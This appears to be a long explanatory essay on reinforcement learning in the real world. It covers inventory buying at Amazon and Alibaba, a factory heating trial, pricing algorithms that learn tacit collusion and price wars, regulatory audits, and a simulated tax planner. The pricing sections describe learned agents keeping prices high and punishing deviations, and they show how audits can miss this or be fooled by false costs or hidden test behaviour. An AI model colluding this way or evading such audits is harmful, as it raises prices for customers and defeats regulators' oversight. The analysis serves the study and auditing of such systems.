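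A shop that orders too little loses sales, and one that orders too much ties up money in stock. Classical formulas for choosing how much to order assume steady demand or fixed delivery times, but a large retailer faces more complicated conditions. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes how Amazon trained a neural network to make these decisions.

The network practises on history. The software takes the weekly record of a real product, including its demand, selling price and purchase cost, and lets the network place orders as if it had been in charge at the time. If customers wanted 40 kettles in some week and the network's earlier orders have left only 30 in the simulated warehouse, the software credits it with 30 sales. The week's reward is

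price × units sold − cost × units ordered.

Each step is simple arithmetic, so the software can calculate how a slight change to each number in the network would have changed the total reward, and it adjusts the numbers accordingly. Madeka and colleagues trained the network on 104 weeks of data from 80,000 products and tested it on 19 later weeks. Starting from the stock that a standard formula would have left, the network earned 79 percent as much as an imaginary buyer who knows the future. The standard formula earned 65 percent, and its best hand-adjusted version earned 74 percent.

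Sales records do not show how much customers would have bought while a product was out of stock, so the researchers estimated it from visits to the product's web page. If 1,000 visits while a kettle was in stock led to 50 sales, they assumed that 400 visits while it was out of stock would have led to another 20.

Replay works only if the history would have been the same whatever the network ordered. Madeka and colleagues therefore assume that orders have no effect on demand, prices, purchase costs or delivery times. In return they get a strong guarantee. If products are also independent of one another, then with probability at least 1 − δ the replay's estimate of every policy's average total reward is off by at most

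(R_max − R_min) × T × √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of products, N the number of policies under comparison, T the number of weeks, and R_max and R_min the highest and lowest possible weekly rewards. With 80,000 products, a million policies and δ at 0.05, the error is at most about 1 percent of the possible range. In many other reinforcement learning problems, the amount of data required can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

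### What the replay leaves out

The guarantee covers errors from having too few products, but not errors in the assumption itself. In the replay, a customer who finds an empty shelf comes back the next week as usual. Suppose 100 people each buy a packet of coffee every week, and the shop runs out for one week. The replay counts 100 lost sales. If ten of those people switch to another shop for good, the first shop loses 510 more sales over the remaining 51 weeks of the year. A policy trained on the replay would account for less than a sixth of the lost sales, and would tend to keep too little coffee in stock.

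The assumption also rules out suppliers who raise their prices or deliver more slowly when orders grow, and the independence condition rules out customers who buy a different brand when their usual one is missing. Any of these behaviors could give a policy a lasting tendency that looks profitable in every replay. Testing the policy on more history would not help, because every replay would rest on the same assumptions.

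Madeka and colleagues warn that the replay can mislead because it assumes suppliers always deliver the full order. When deliveries often fall short, a policy that always buys more may do better in reality than one that looks superior in the replay, because it keeps a larger buffer. They recommend constantly recalibrating the replay against reality. They also note that a policy becomes cautious if leftover stock counts as worthless at the end of the replay, and buys freely if it can sell that stock back at a high price. In their experiments, however, different ways of valuing leftover stock made little difference to performance.

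### The live buying trials

Amazon tested the network on 10,000 products for 26 weeks, randomly assigning each product to either the network or the existing buying system. The network's products had about 12 percent less stock, give or take 6 points, with no detectable change in revenue. If the network's tendency to hold less stock had driven many customers away from particular products, revenue from its products should have fallen. But the trial could not detect customers who left the shop altogether, because they would have stopped buying products from both groups.

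In *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2024) then fixed the fault in the deliveries. They trained a second network to predict how much of an order would arrive and when, including orders that arrive in several parts or never arrive in full. They put these predictions into the replay, trained a new buying policy, and tested it twice.

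| Change compared with the existing system | First policy | Second policy, first trial | Second policy, second trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock held | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Units ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | No clear change |
| Sales | No clear change | +3.4% | +1.8% |
| Reward | No clear change | +3.5% | +2.7% |

(The first column describes the trial that Madeka and colleagues reported, with a somewhat different estimate of the reduction in stock.)

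Both policies were trained on essentially the same reward, but the first held less stock than the old system and the second held more. Some of the difference may come from the products and months in each trial, and the researchers chose the policy for the last trial because they expected it to hold about as much stock as the old system. The more realistic deliveries in the second policy's training probably account for part of the difference, because in replays that policy also placed larger orders, especially for products whose suppliers often delivered less than was ordered. Someone who knew only the reward could not have predicted whether a policy would hold more or less stock than the old system, because that also depended on the simulated conditions it was trained in.

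The first policy ordered 31 percent more units, sold about the same number and ended up with less stock, which suggests that many of the extra units never arrived. In its training, suppliers always delivered in full. It may therefore have kept reordering goods that suppliers had failed to send, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

Andaz and colleagues checked whether suppliers responded to the new policy. They compared the errors in their delivery predictions for products that the new policy bought with the errors for products that the old system bought, and found almost no significant differences. This suggests that suppliers did not respond to the new ordering pattern in ways the predictions missed. They report no similar check of customers' responses.

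### A stocking rule inside the network

Alibaba, which owns the Chinese shopping site Tmall, took a different approach. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepStock*, built a classical stocking rule into the network's output. The network chooses a target level of stock, and the order is

max(target − stock in the warehouse or on its way, 0).

If the target is 500 units and the shop has 320 in the warehouse and 100 on the way, it orders 80. A second rule bases the order, or the target, on past and predicted demand, so products in higher demand get larger orders.

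Columbia Business School explains in a summary of the research that networks without such rules sometimes failed to learn to avoid large orders when stock was already high. In Alibaba's tests on past data, its preferred training method did far worse without the two rules. The share of days on which products were out of stock was 10 percentage points higher, and goods stayed in the warehouse six days longer. This was an ordinary failure to learn, not reward hacking, because the network did badly even on the quantities in its own objective.

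How firmly the rule restricts the network is less clear. Xie and colleagues describe it as a direct restriction on what the policy can do. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, disagrees, arguing that the network could learn to undo the rule. The formula supports Rawat. The network takes the current stock as an input when it sets the target, so it could order 500 units at any stock level by always setting the target 500 above the current stock. The rule makes sensible behaviour easier to learn but doesn't rule out other behaviour.

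Someone reading the formula might therefore think it guarantees something it does not. An auditor could learn more from a paired test by adding 100 units to a product's stock, changing nothing else, and checking whether the order falls by 100 or reaches zero. If the order falls by less than 100 and stays above zero, the network is raising its target as stock grows.

Alibaba's policy now manages all the products the company itself sells on Tmall, covering more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. The live results are good, but each has a weakness. In a July 2024 pilot, the share of days on which products were out of stock fell by 0.83 percentage points and goods spent 9.5 fewer days in the warehouse, but Alibaba had picked products with serious stock problems, and such products tend to improve anyway. In April 2025, the policy cut storage time by one day for imported products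 and two days for domestic ones without causing more shortages, but the comparison was with a simulation of the old system. In July and August 2025, imported products spent 20 percent less time in storage than a year before, but many other things may have changed in that year.

### A heating network that kept its habits

University researchers ran a much smaller trial at a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for a heating network with a boiler, a heat store and two units that burn gas to produce heat and electricity. The controller trained in a simulator whose totals for gas and electricity came within 6 percent of real measurements. Its reward combined energy and maintenance costs with penalties for low temperatures and for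 switching equipment on too often. After training, the controller ran the real network for three days.

| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, learned | Live, rules | Live, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Average run of a heat-and-power unit (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
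| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

In the simulator, the learned controller beat the hand-written rules on everything except how long the units ran between stops. In the real network, it was better only on CO₂, and only slightly. Three days is a short trial, and the network's starting temperatures differed between the two live runs, so the small differences mean little. But the learned controller's temperature shortfall was more than three times that of the rules, which is harder to attribute to these limitations.

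The controller's behavior carried over from the simulator to the factory much better than its results did. In both, it kept the heat store in constant use, switching often between filling and emptying it, and never turned on the second heat-and-power unit, although nobody had asked for either behavior. Lademann and colleagues think that using the store this way kept temperatures stable but missed chances to generate electricity when prices were high. They suggest three causes: the controller had no forecasts, it gave too little weight to later rewards, and the balance of costs and penalties may have been wrong.

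These habits are a clear example of dispositions in a live optimizer. They were not part of the reward, but anyone who had watched the simulation could have predicted them. In live operation, the controller also scored worse than the rules on its own reward, so the habits were not reward hacking. The trial suggests that a simulator can show what a controller tends to do even when it predicts poorly how well that will work.

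### How common these systems are

Rawat concluded that live uses of reinforcement learning outside games and robotics are rare and that few are adequately documented. Many papers that call an application "real-world" report only simulations or tests on past data. Lademann and colleagues also know of very few studies that tried reinforcement learning on a real industrial energy system.

Almost all the confirmed cases come from a handful of very large companies, including Google, Meta, Alibaba and the Chinese ride-hailing firm DiDi. Rawat lists one exception outside the technology industry, a Chinese budget hotel chain that used a learned policy to choose its average discount. Learning usually controls a small part of a larger system. At DiDi, it estimates the value of having a driver in each area, and a conventional solver uses the estimates to match drivers with passengers. At Meta, it tunes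 an existing formula for advertising bids, and only the tuned formula goes into use. The gains over existing systems are typically one or two percent.

Even the number of cases is uncertain. Luo and colleagues based their method on the one that cools Google's data centres, but Rawat doesn't count those data centres as a confirmed case without a public first-hand source showing that reinforcement learning controls the cooling.

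### Why there are few reports of misbehaviour

Constraints were essential in the cooling plants, since the reward alone would have been highest with no cooling at all. They are an obvious explanation for the lack of reported reward hacking, but there is little direct evidence that they stopped anything harmful, because the old rules also produced the forbidden actions that Luo and colleagues describe. Constraints explain even less in inventory buying, where Amazon's replay placed no limits on order size and Alibaba's stocking rule does not strictly exclude any order.

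Supervision probably mattered more in the cooling plants. Engineers regularly compared the controller's choices with those of the old rules, either company could switch it off, and it lost control automatically if it broke a constraint by too much. The Darmstadt factory had a similar fallback. These arrangements can prevent damage without removing the tendency that would cause it. They would be hard to copy in a business that manages a million stock levels.

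The cooling controller has also had little time to go wrong. In two three-month tests, it ran on alternate days, for a total of about 90 days. This explanation doesn't work for inventory buying, because Alibaba's policy has made a vast number of decisions.

Limited disclosure is a more serious problem. Most of these accounts come from the companies that built the systems, and Xie and colleagues write that they and their counterparts at other retailers omit many details for confidentiality. Companies also have little reason to publish failed trials, and the heating trial, which had disappointing results, came from a university.

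Even full disclosure would not be enough if companies measured only what they optimized, because reward hacking raises the proxy by definition and a report on the proxy alone would show a success. Alibaba published two measures, the share of days on which a product runs out and the time goods spend in storage, and trained its policy on the same two. The first measure counts a day without stock the same whether one customer goes without or a thousand do, so a policy could hold much less stock by running out on the busiest day of the year. Nothing suggests that Alibaba's policy does this, but the published results would not show it. For one comparison, Xie and colleagues chose July and August because Tmall has no major promotions then. Luo and colleagues similarly inferred that people in the buildings were comfortable from the controller mostly keeping to its constraints.

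Another possibility is that little reward hacking has occurred because these proxies are good. A meter measures energy directly, and a retailer does want to sell more from a smaller warehouse. A good proxy, close supervision and short trials are enough to explain why there has been little reward hacking in cooling. For inventory, the published evidence doesn't show whether the proxy is good or the policy caused harm that nobody measured. A retailer could test this by using the learned policy to stock warehouses in some regions and the old system in others, then comparing how many customers in each region were still buying from it a year later.

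## Pricing algorithms that learn to punish price cuts

Amazon could train its buying network on past records because it assumed that the network's orders would not change prices. A pricing algorithm's rivals, however, may respond to every price it sets. In simulations, algorithms that learned against each other kept prices high and responded to a price cut with a price war, although nobody had programmed them to do either. The algorithms maximise profit, which is what sellers want, so this is not reward hacking, but it harms the sellers' customers.

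### How two sellers learn

The best-known experiment, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), simulated two sellers of similar products, each using an algorithm to pick one of 15 prices in every period. With prices expressed in dollars for convenience, each unit costs $1 to supply and the options run from $1.43 to $1.97. If each seller chose the most profitable price given the other's, both would charge about $1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist owning both firms would charge about $1.93. The algorithms start without either figure and cannot send each other messages. Each one's only inputs are the two prices from the previous period and its own profit.

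They use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that stores everything it has learned in a table. Two sellers with 15 prices each can leave the market in 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each situation the table has 15 cells, one for every price the seller could charge next, which makes 3,375 cells in all. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After every period the algorithm updates the cell it has just used:

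new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation).

The learning rate α, here 0.15, sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor δ, here 0.95, makes later profits count for less.

Suppose there are 1,000 potential customers in each period. Under the experiment's demand formula, each seller earns $323 if both charge $1.78. A seller that drops to $1.62 while the other stays at $1.78 earns $355. If both then charge $1.54, each earns only $250. Staying at $1.78 forever is worth 323 / (1 − 0.95) = $6,460. Suppose the cell for undercutting holds $6,500, so undercutting looks better. Suppose also that the price war that follows leaves the seller in a situation worth $6,200. Undercutting once lowers the cell to 0.85 × 6,500 + 0.15 × (355 + 0.95 × 6,200) = $6,462. A second try lowers it to $6,429, so undercutting now looks worse than staying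 at $1.78.

The algorithms have to try prices that look bad in order to learn about them. At first they choose entirely at random. In the main version of the experiment, the chance of a random price falls to 67 percent after 100,000 periods and to about 2 percent after a million. Calvano and colleagues ended a session when neither algorithm had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods.

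### High prices

They measured the outcome by the profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per seller, π_N the profit at competitive prices and π_M the profit at monopoly prices. A gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. In the example, competitive prices earn each seller $223 and monopoly prices $338, so charging $1.78 gives a gain of 0.87.

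The average gain across 1,000 sessions was 85 percent. It stayed between 70 and 90 percent when the researchers varied the learning rate and the amount of exploration. It fell to 64 percent with three sellers and to 56 percent with four.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because two badly trained algorithms could overcharge by mistake. Economists usually reserve the word for high prices sustained by a threat that a seller that undercuts can expect to lose more in the price war than it gained. Such a threat works only if sellers remember past prices and give some weight to future profits. When Calvano and colleagues removed the algorithms' memory, the profit gain was small. When they lowered δ to 0.35, so that later profits hardly counted, the gain fell to 16 percent. Both results suggest that something like a threat was keeping prices up.

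### Forcing a price cut

The researchers tested for the threat of punishment with a forced deviation, which means making one party break its usual pattern to see how the system responds. They took a trained pair of algorithms and, for a single period, made one of them charge the price that would earn it the most in that period. Then they let both algorithms follow what they had learned.

The other algorithm cut its own price in the next period. When both had been charging $1.78, it dropped its price to about $1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The algorithm that had been forced to cut also kept its price low, although its rival's price had still been high in the previous period. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the seller's discounted profits in more than 95 percent of cases, typically by 3 to 4 percent.

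Ordinary trading would not have shown any of this. In 64 percent of sessions, both algorithms ended up charging constant prices, and most of the others alternated between two sets of prices. If nobody undercuts it, an algorithm that charges $1.78 until somebody does produces the same records as one that always charges $1.78. The first is disposed to respond to undercutting, but undercutting never occurs, partly because the expected response makes it unprofitable. Similarly, if Deliveroo's ranking deterred riders from striking, its records could have lacked evidence of how the ranking treated riders who did.

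The specification doesn't help either, since it gives each algorithm only the goal of maximising profit. Calvano and colleagues had the complete finished tables, which contain the response to every situation. But the tables differed so much between sessions that the researchers could not describe a typical strategy by reading or averaging them.

### A price war after a price rise

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 trained pairs. In 1,013 of them, the rival again responded to a forced price cut by lowering its own price. They then forced one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps the rival. The rival still cut its price in 960 pairs, from about $1.78 to $1.51, before both returned to their old prices.

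This undermines the simplest reading, that the algorithms detect and punish cheating. In 914 of the pairs, all 225 situations eventually lead back to the same prices or the same cycle. High prices therefore return after any disturbance, and we can't tell why from the return alone. Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, pointing out that after a small forced cut both prices first fall further, which wouldn't happen if the system were simply sliding back to its resting point. That is a fair argument against a passive return, but it doesn't show that the price war is a response specifically to price cuts.

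Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concede that a punishment rule may respond to any departure from the agreed prices, including a rise. The standard forced price cut lost money in 92 percent of their pairs, much as in the original study. But they also calculated that the best possible plan against each rival's fixed strategy raised profits by 17.5 percent on average, which is a more damaging result. The algorithms had not found such plans because they had stopped exploring.

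This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported that in about half their sessions neither algorithm could improve on its strategy, and that the average loss from not using the best strategy was 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe those figures as one-step losses. A seller may gain little by changing one price and then returning to its usual behaviour, but much more by changing a whole sequence of prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained their pairs of algorithms somewhat differently, which may explain part of the gap.

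The algorithms still have a disposition despite this criticism, but "punishes price cuts" describes it too narrowly. They reliably start a price war when a price moves out of pattern, which makes a single undercut unprofitable. An auditor should therefore force prices both up and down, as in a paired test, and try deviations that last several periods. Whether the disposition involves any intention is a separate question.

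The tendency also depends more on the pairing than on either algorithm alone. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 percent, although it recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off before changing partners, so a similar measure based on prices fell by 80 percent and could not recover. A regulator that tested one seller's software against a stand-in rival could easily mistake it for harmless.

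### Too little exploration

Some critics think the high prices result mainly from the algorithms' failure to learn. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that the economists Abada and Lambin attribute them to imperfect exploration, and that the table's initial values alone can determine whether prices end up high. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, lists studies in which algorithms without memory, which cannot punish price cuts, also arrived at high prices. When other researchers had the algorithms update the value of every price in each period, including prices they had not charged, prices fell to about the competitive level.

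That last result suggests a remedy as well as an explanation, because changing how the software learns can remove the tendency. Forced deviations may still reveal something, since a habit that an algorithm keeps because it has explored too little can still make undercutting costly for its rival.

Firms may also never switch learning off. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) studies algorithms that keep exploring at a constant rate in a simple game where each player gains by cheating, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. The algorithms never settle permanently on one strategy, so the useful measure is the share of time they spend cooperating. Forcing a deviation in such a system would reveal only the strategy it was using at the time.

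### A century of training

The other common criticism is that the algorithms learn too slowly. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, notes that fuel stations in Germany change prices about once an hour. At that rate, the million or so periods that Q-learning needs would take 114 years.

Frick also explains why the process is so slow. Visiting each of the 3,375 cells 20 times takes at least 67,500 periods of random prices. The algorithms cannot learn to collude during that phase, because a rival that prices at random is as likely to charge a high price after an undercut as after anything else. Undercutting therefore does not reduce later profits, and the algorithm learns to undercut. The algorithms can learn threats only once both mostly follow their own tables, and by then they are exploring much less.

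Deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with neural networks, can shorten the learning time. When a network learns about a price of $1.62, it also adjusts its estimates for nearby prices. Frick trained pairs of these algorithms in the same simulated market. After about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years of hourly pricing, they charged high prices backed by effective threats to punish price cuts.

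The results were much weaker than those of Q-learning, however. The average profit gain was about 30 percent, below Frick's 40 percent benchmark for sellers choosing prices at random. Only 36 percent of the forced cuts were unprofitable. That share had been 41 percent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level, so the share alone is weak evidence that the algorithms have learned to defend high prices. Another deep learning method, PPO, reached gains above 80 percent in about 5,000 periods, but it did so by charging high prices whatever the rival did.

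Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, used a harder test modelled on airlines, in which each seller has a fixed number of seats to sell before departure. In the last period there is no time left for a price war, so a seller that reasoned perfectly would undercut its rival. The rival would expect this and undercut one period earlier, and repeating this reasoning back to the first day of sales rules out collusion in theory. Two common deep learning methods, PPO and DQN, still learned to collude and used price wars to sustain the collusion. They priced competitively only when the researchers deliberately made the training unstable.

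So slow learning is a feature of Q-learning more than of pricing algorithms in general. Firms could also do most training in a simulator, although what an algorithm learns there may not carry over to competition with a real rival. All of these experiments use simplified markets, and none shows how often commercial software behaves this way.

### Blind algorithms

An auditor might try checking what information an algorithm receives instead of running experiments. The economist Joseph Harrington suggested that in a simple market like this one, the law could prohibit algorithms that base their prices on a rival's past prices. An algorithm that doesn't receive those prices should be unable to punish a rival for cutting them.

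Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, tested this by letting each algorithm see only its own previous price. Over 100 simulations, prices still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one. When Courthoud forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other carried on as before because it could not see the cut. The algorithm that had been forced to cut then lowered its price further, lost money for a few periods and brought its price back up.

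This self-punishment survives because the algorithm rarely tries a random price late in training. When it does try an undercut, it earns more at once but then drops its price even lower, as it usually does, and the update attributes the resulting loss to the undercut. To learn that it could keep undercutting without any reaction, it would have to explore twice in a row, which happens once in 10,000 periods if it explores 1 percent of the time.

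Courthoud admits that people may disagree about whether this is collusion. Customers pay high prices either way, and checking the inputs would have cleared both algorithms. The simulation had only five prices and a market in which customers switched sellers easily, so it shows that the check can fail but not how often.

Courthoud proposes instead to retrain one algorithm from scratch while its rival's strategy stays fixed. The retrained algorithm learns to exploit a colluding rival and earns more, but it has nothing to exploit if the rival charges the competitive price. This fits the later finding that the best plan against a trained rival is very profitable. But no regulator could freeze a live market for the months or years that retraining would take. Retraining on recorded data instead changed prices in the expected direction, but it did not raise profits significantly in the original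 two-seller setting.

### Measuring regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that needs only one seller's records and no access to its code. It measures regret, the extra profit the seller could have earned by consistently replacing some of its prices with others while its rivals' prices stayed as they were. Over T rounds,

regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)],

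where p_t is the price in round t, u_t(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that round, and σ is a rule that says which price to use in place of each original one.

Suppose a shop sells lamps that cost it $10 each. Over ten days, it charges $20 on the six weekdays and $16 on the four weekend days. The table shows its daily sales and profit at each price.

| | $16 | $18 | $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
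| Weekday | 8 sold, $48 | 7 sold, $56 | 5 sold, $50 (charged) |
| Weekend day | 10 sold, $60 (charged) | 4 sold, $32 | 1 sold, $10 |

Replacing $20 with $18 would have earned $6 more on each of six days, or $36 in total. No replacement for $16 would have earned more. The regret is therefore $3.60 a day.

A simpler measure compares the shop's total profit of $540 with what the best single price would have earned. Charging $16 throughout would have earned $528, and either of the other two prices would have earned less, so the shop passes. Hartline and colleagues reject this measure because a seller with private knowledge of its customers could hide collusion from it in the same way.

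The audit relies on a competitive seller's regret shrinking towards zero as it learns to do the best it can against the prices it faces, whereas a colluding seller keeps passing up sales that a lower price would win. In Calvano and colleagues' market, two sellers charging $1.78 would each forgo about $32 a period, a tenth of their profit. Unlike a forced deviation, the audit ignores how the rival would react, so it doesn't have to establish whether a threat or a mistake keeps prices high. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that it can identify sellers of both kinds. Some incompetent but innocent firms would also fail, which Hartline and colleagues accept because good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain.

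The auditor still has to estimate what would have happened at prices the seller did not charge. If an algorithm picks its prices partly at random, the auditor can do this from the records. Suppose it charges $18 on a random tenth of days and sells seven lamps on each of them. The auditor counts 70 lamps for each of those days and none for every other day, which gives an estimate of seven lamps a day at $18. For this estimate, the 2024 version required the seller to give every price some chance of being chosen in every round.

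*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) dropped that requirement. For a price the seller never uses, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much as it does at the next lower price it uses. This is the highest plausible figure, since customers rarely buy more when a price goes up. Missing data therefore counts against the seller, but a shop that never charges $13 can still pass if its regret is low even on that assumption.

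The amount of data the method needs is a practical problem. With ten prices up to $1, a regret threshold of 5 cents a round and a probability of at least 2 percent for every price in use, the theorem guarantees 95 percent confidence only after about 1.7 billion rounds. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the method suits busy online markets better than a lamp shop.

### When the auditor doesn't know the costs

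Regret also depends on what the goods cost the seller, which the auditor may not know. If the lamps cost $13 instead of $10, then on weekdays $18 and $20 both earn $35, and on weekends $16 is still the best price. The same ten days of records would then show no regret. An auditor who thinks the cost could be anywhere from $9 to $14 therefore has to pass the shop.

The 2025 paper shows that this can happen without anyone lying about costs. In its simulations, two Q-learning sellers with true costs of 0.10 and 0.20 mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only 0.003 if the auditor assumed a cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit at its true cost but pass at the assumed cost.

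Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry, and that vendors of pricing software could be required to record the costs sellers enter. This makes the audit less automatic, because someone has to decide which costs to believe.

### Fuel stations in Germany

The main field evidence comes from a study of German fuel stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu. As Frick summarises it, profit margins rose by almost a third when two nearby competitors both adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one did. The rise took a couple of years.

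The pattern points to interaction between algorithms, because a single adopter should also have benefited if the software simply predicted demand better. It is much weaker evidence of learned price wars. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, notes that the researchers could not observe the algorithms. Fuel pricing software may also learn from fixed datasets instead of by trial and error in the market, which would make it quite different from the simulated sellers.

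People also collude tacitly, and Werner compared them with Q-learning algorithms in the same simple market. With two sellers, prices were higher in markets run entirely by algorithms than in markets that included people. With three sellers, markets with one algorithm and two people were more competitive than markets with only people. The risk of collusion so depends on how many rivals use such software. In a survey that Werner cites, 27 percent of the pricing tools available to sellers on sites such as Amazon were advertised as self-learning, and 44 percent used simpler methods such as fixed rules.

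### Pricing software and US law

American law treats two kinds of pricing software very differently. One kind pools data from competitors. RealPage's software, for example, collects rents and occupancy rates from subscribing landlords and uses them to recommend rents. Ye cites an estimate that the software costs American tenants an extra $3.8 billion a year. The Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords were using the software to share confidential information and align their rents. San Francisco banned automated rent-setting the same year.

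The other kind learns by itself from public prices and its own profits, like the algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main federal law against price-fixing, has been hard to apply to these algorithms because recent court decisions require an agreement between the firms, as Hartline and colleagues explained in 2024. In 1993, the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Courts can infer an agreement from additional circumstantial evidence, but two algorithms that have never exchanged a message may not leave any. Judges have also doubted that they could devise a remedy, since they can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react.

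A vendor that supplies the same self-learning algorithm to several competitors falls in between. Hartline and colleagues argue that if the vendor knows the algorithm produces high prices, it may already be breaking the law by coordinating its clients.

In a case like RealPage's, an audit can sensibly begin by checking what data goes into the software and where it comes from. For software that learns by itself, Courthoud's blind algorithms show that the same check can miss the problem.

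Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand the software and test it in a simulated copy of the market, which they could not do with a human manager. Hartline and colleagues object that nobody can try every input, and that a firm could hide bad behaviour from the test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. They would instead make it illegal to use a pricing algorithm that fails the regret audit, without requiring proof of an agreement. An authority could use the audit to find suspicious sellers, then run both rivals' software together and force deviations, since either program might price competitively against an unfamiliar algorithm.

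## A simulated tax planner

A pricing algorithm learns while its rivals adapt to it. Governments face a similar problem when they change tax rates, because people may respond by working less or moving income to another year. Researchers have trained two planners on small simulated versions of this problem, one to maximise a welfare formula and the other to win votes. Both learned rules that nobody had written down, and the rules depended heavily on how the simulated population behaved.

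### Gatherers, builders and a planner

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, introduced the first of these planners at the software company Salesforce. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in a later study also called *The AI Economist*, tested a revised version. The economy is a computer game in which four or ten simulated workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house uses up one unit of wood and one of stone. It earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on that worker's skill. Every action costs effort, and reinforcement learning trains each worker to maximise

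u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L,

where C is the worker's coins, L is its total effort, and η is a positive number that makes each extra coin count for less than the one before. The workers soon specialise, although nobody programmed them to. The least skilled gather materials and sell them, while the most skilled buy materials and build.

A game lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year the planner, another neural network, picks a rate between 0 and 100 percent for each of seven income brackets. It receives data on prices, past incomes and what each worker owns, but not on skill. At the end of the year, the game collects the tax and shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner's main objective is

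welfare = equality × productivity.

Productivity is the total number of coins the workers have. Equality is 1 − G × N/(N − 1), where N is the number of workers and G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if all workers have the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything.

Suppose four workers end the game with 100, 100, 200 and 400 coins. Productivity is 800, equality is 0.58, and welfare, the product of the two, is 467. A tax that leaves them with 125, 125, 175 and 275 coins cuts productivity to 700 but raises equality to 0.76 and welfare to 533. If each worker had 117 coins, welfare would be 467, the same as before the tax, even though the economy would be 42 percent poorer. Zheng and colleagues built this trade-off into the planner when they chose to multiply productivity by equality. They also trained planners on a second objective, a sum of the workers'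 utilities that gives more weight to the poor.

Training the workers and the planner together is unstable. If the planner tries very high taxes before the workers have learned to earn money, the workers may learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the workers practise without taxes, then gradually raised the highest rate allowed. They kept the planner's choices largely random until the workers had learned to respond to many rates.

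### The Saez formula

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a free market, with a version of the 2018 US federal income tax, whose rates rise from 10 to 37 percent, and with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. The formula sets the tax rate on an extra coin at income z to

τ(z) = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e).

Here g is the weight that society gives to people who earn more than z, and a is larger when many people earn about z and few earn more. The elasticity e is the percentage by which income rises when the share that people keep rises by 1 percent. If g is 0.4 and a is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 26 percent, and an elasticity of 3 gives 9 percent. The tax rate therefore depends heavily on e, which is hard to measure in a real economy.

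In a simpler economy, where 100 workers each made one decision and nobody traded, the planner arrived at almost the same rates as the formula, which is optimal there. In the trading game with four workers, it beat the formula by 12 percent on equality times productivity and 8 percent on weighted utility. With ten workers, it beat the formula by 8.6 and 2 percent, respectively. The 2020 version beat the formula by 16 percent on equality times productivity. Compared with a free market, that version raised equality by 47 percent and lowered productivity by 11 percent.

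The formula did worse in this game because it assumes that workers' reactions do not affect one another. When the tax on the most skilled builder rises, that worker buys less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the poorest workers earn less even though they don't pay the higher rate. A standard estimate from simulated tax data put the elasticity at 0.87, but the formula produced the most welfare with a value of about 3. The 2022 comparison used the better value, which may be one reason the planner's lead was smaller than in 2020. The planner still had an advantage because the researchers trained it on the objective they used to judge it, equality times productivity, which the formula is not designed to maximise. The planner's lead was smaller on weighted utility, which is the fairer measure because it is closer to what the formula maximises.

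### Rates that change with the population

In the four-worker game, the planner set its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets on either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. Tax rates usually rise or fall steadily with income. Zheng and colleagues write that the economy is too complex for an intuitive explanation of the planner's rates.

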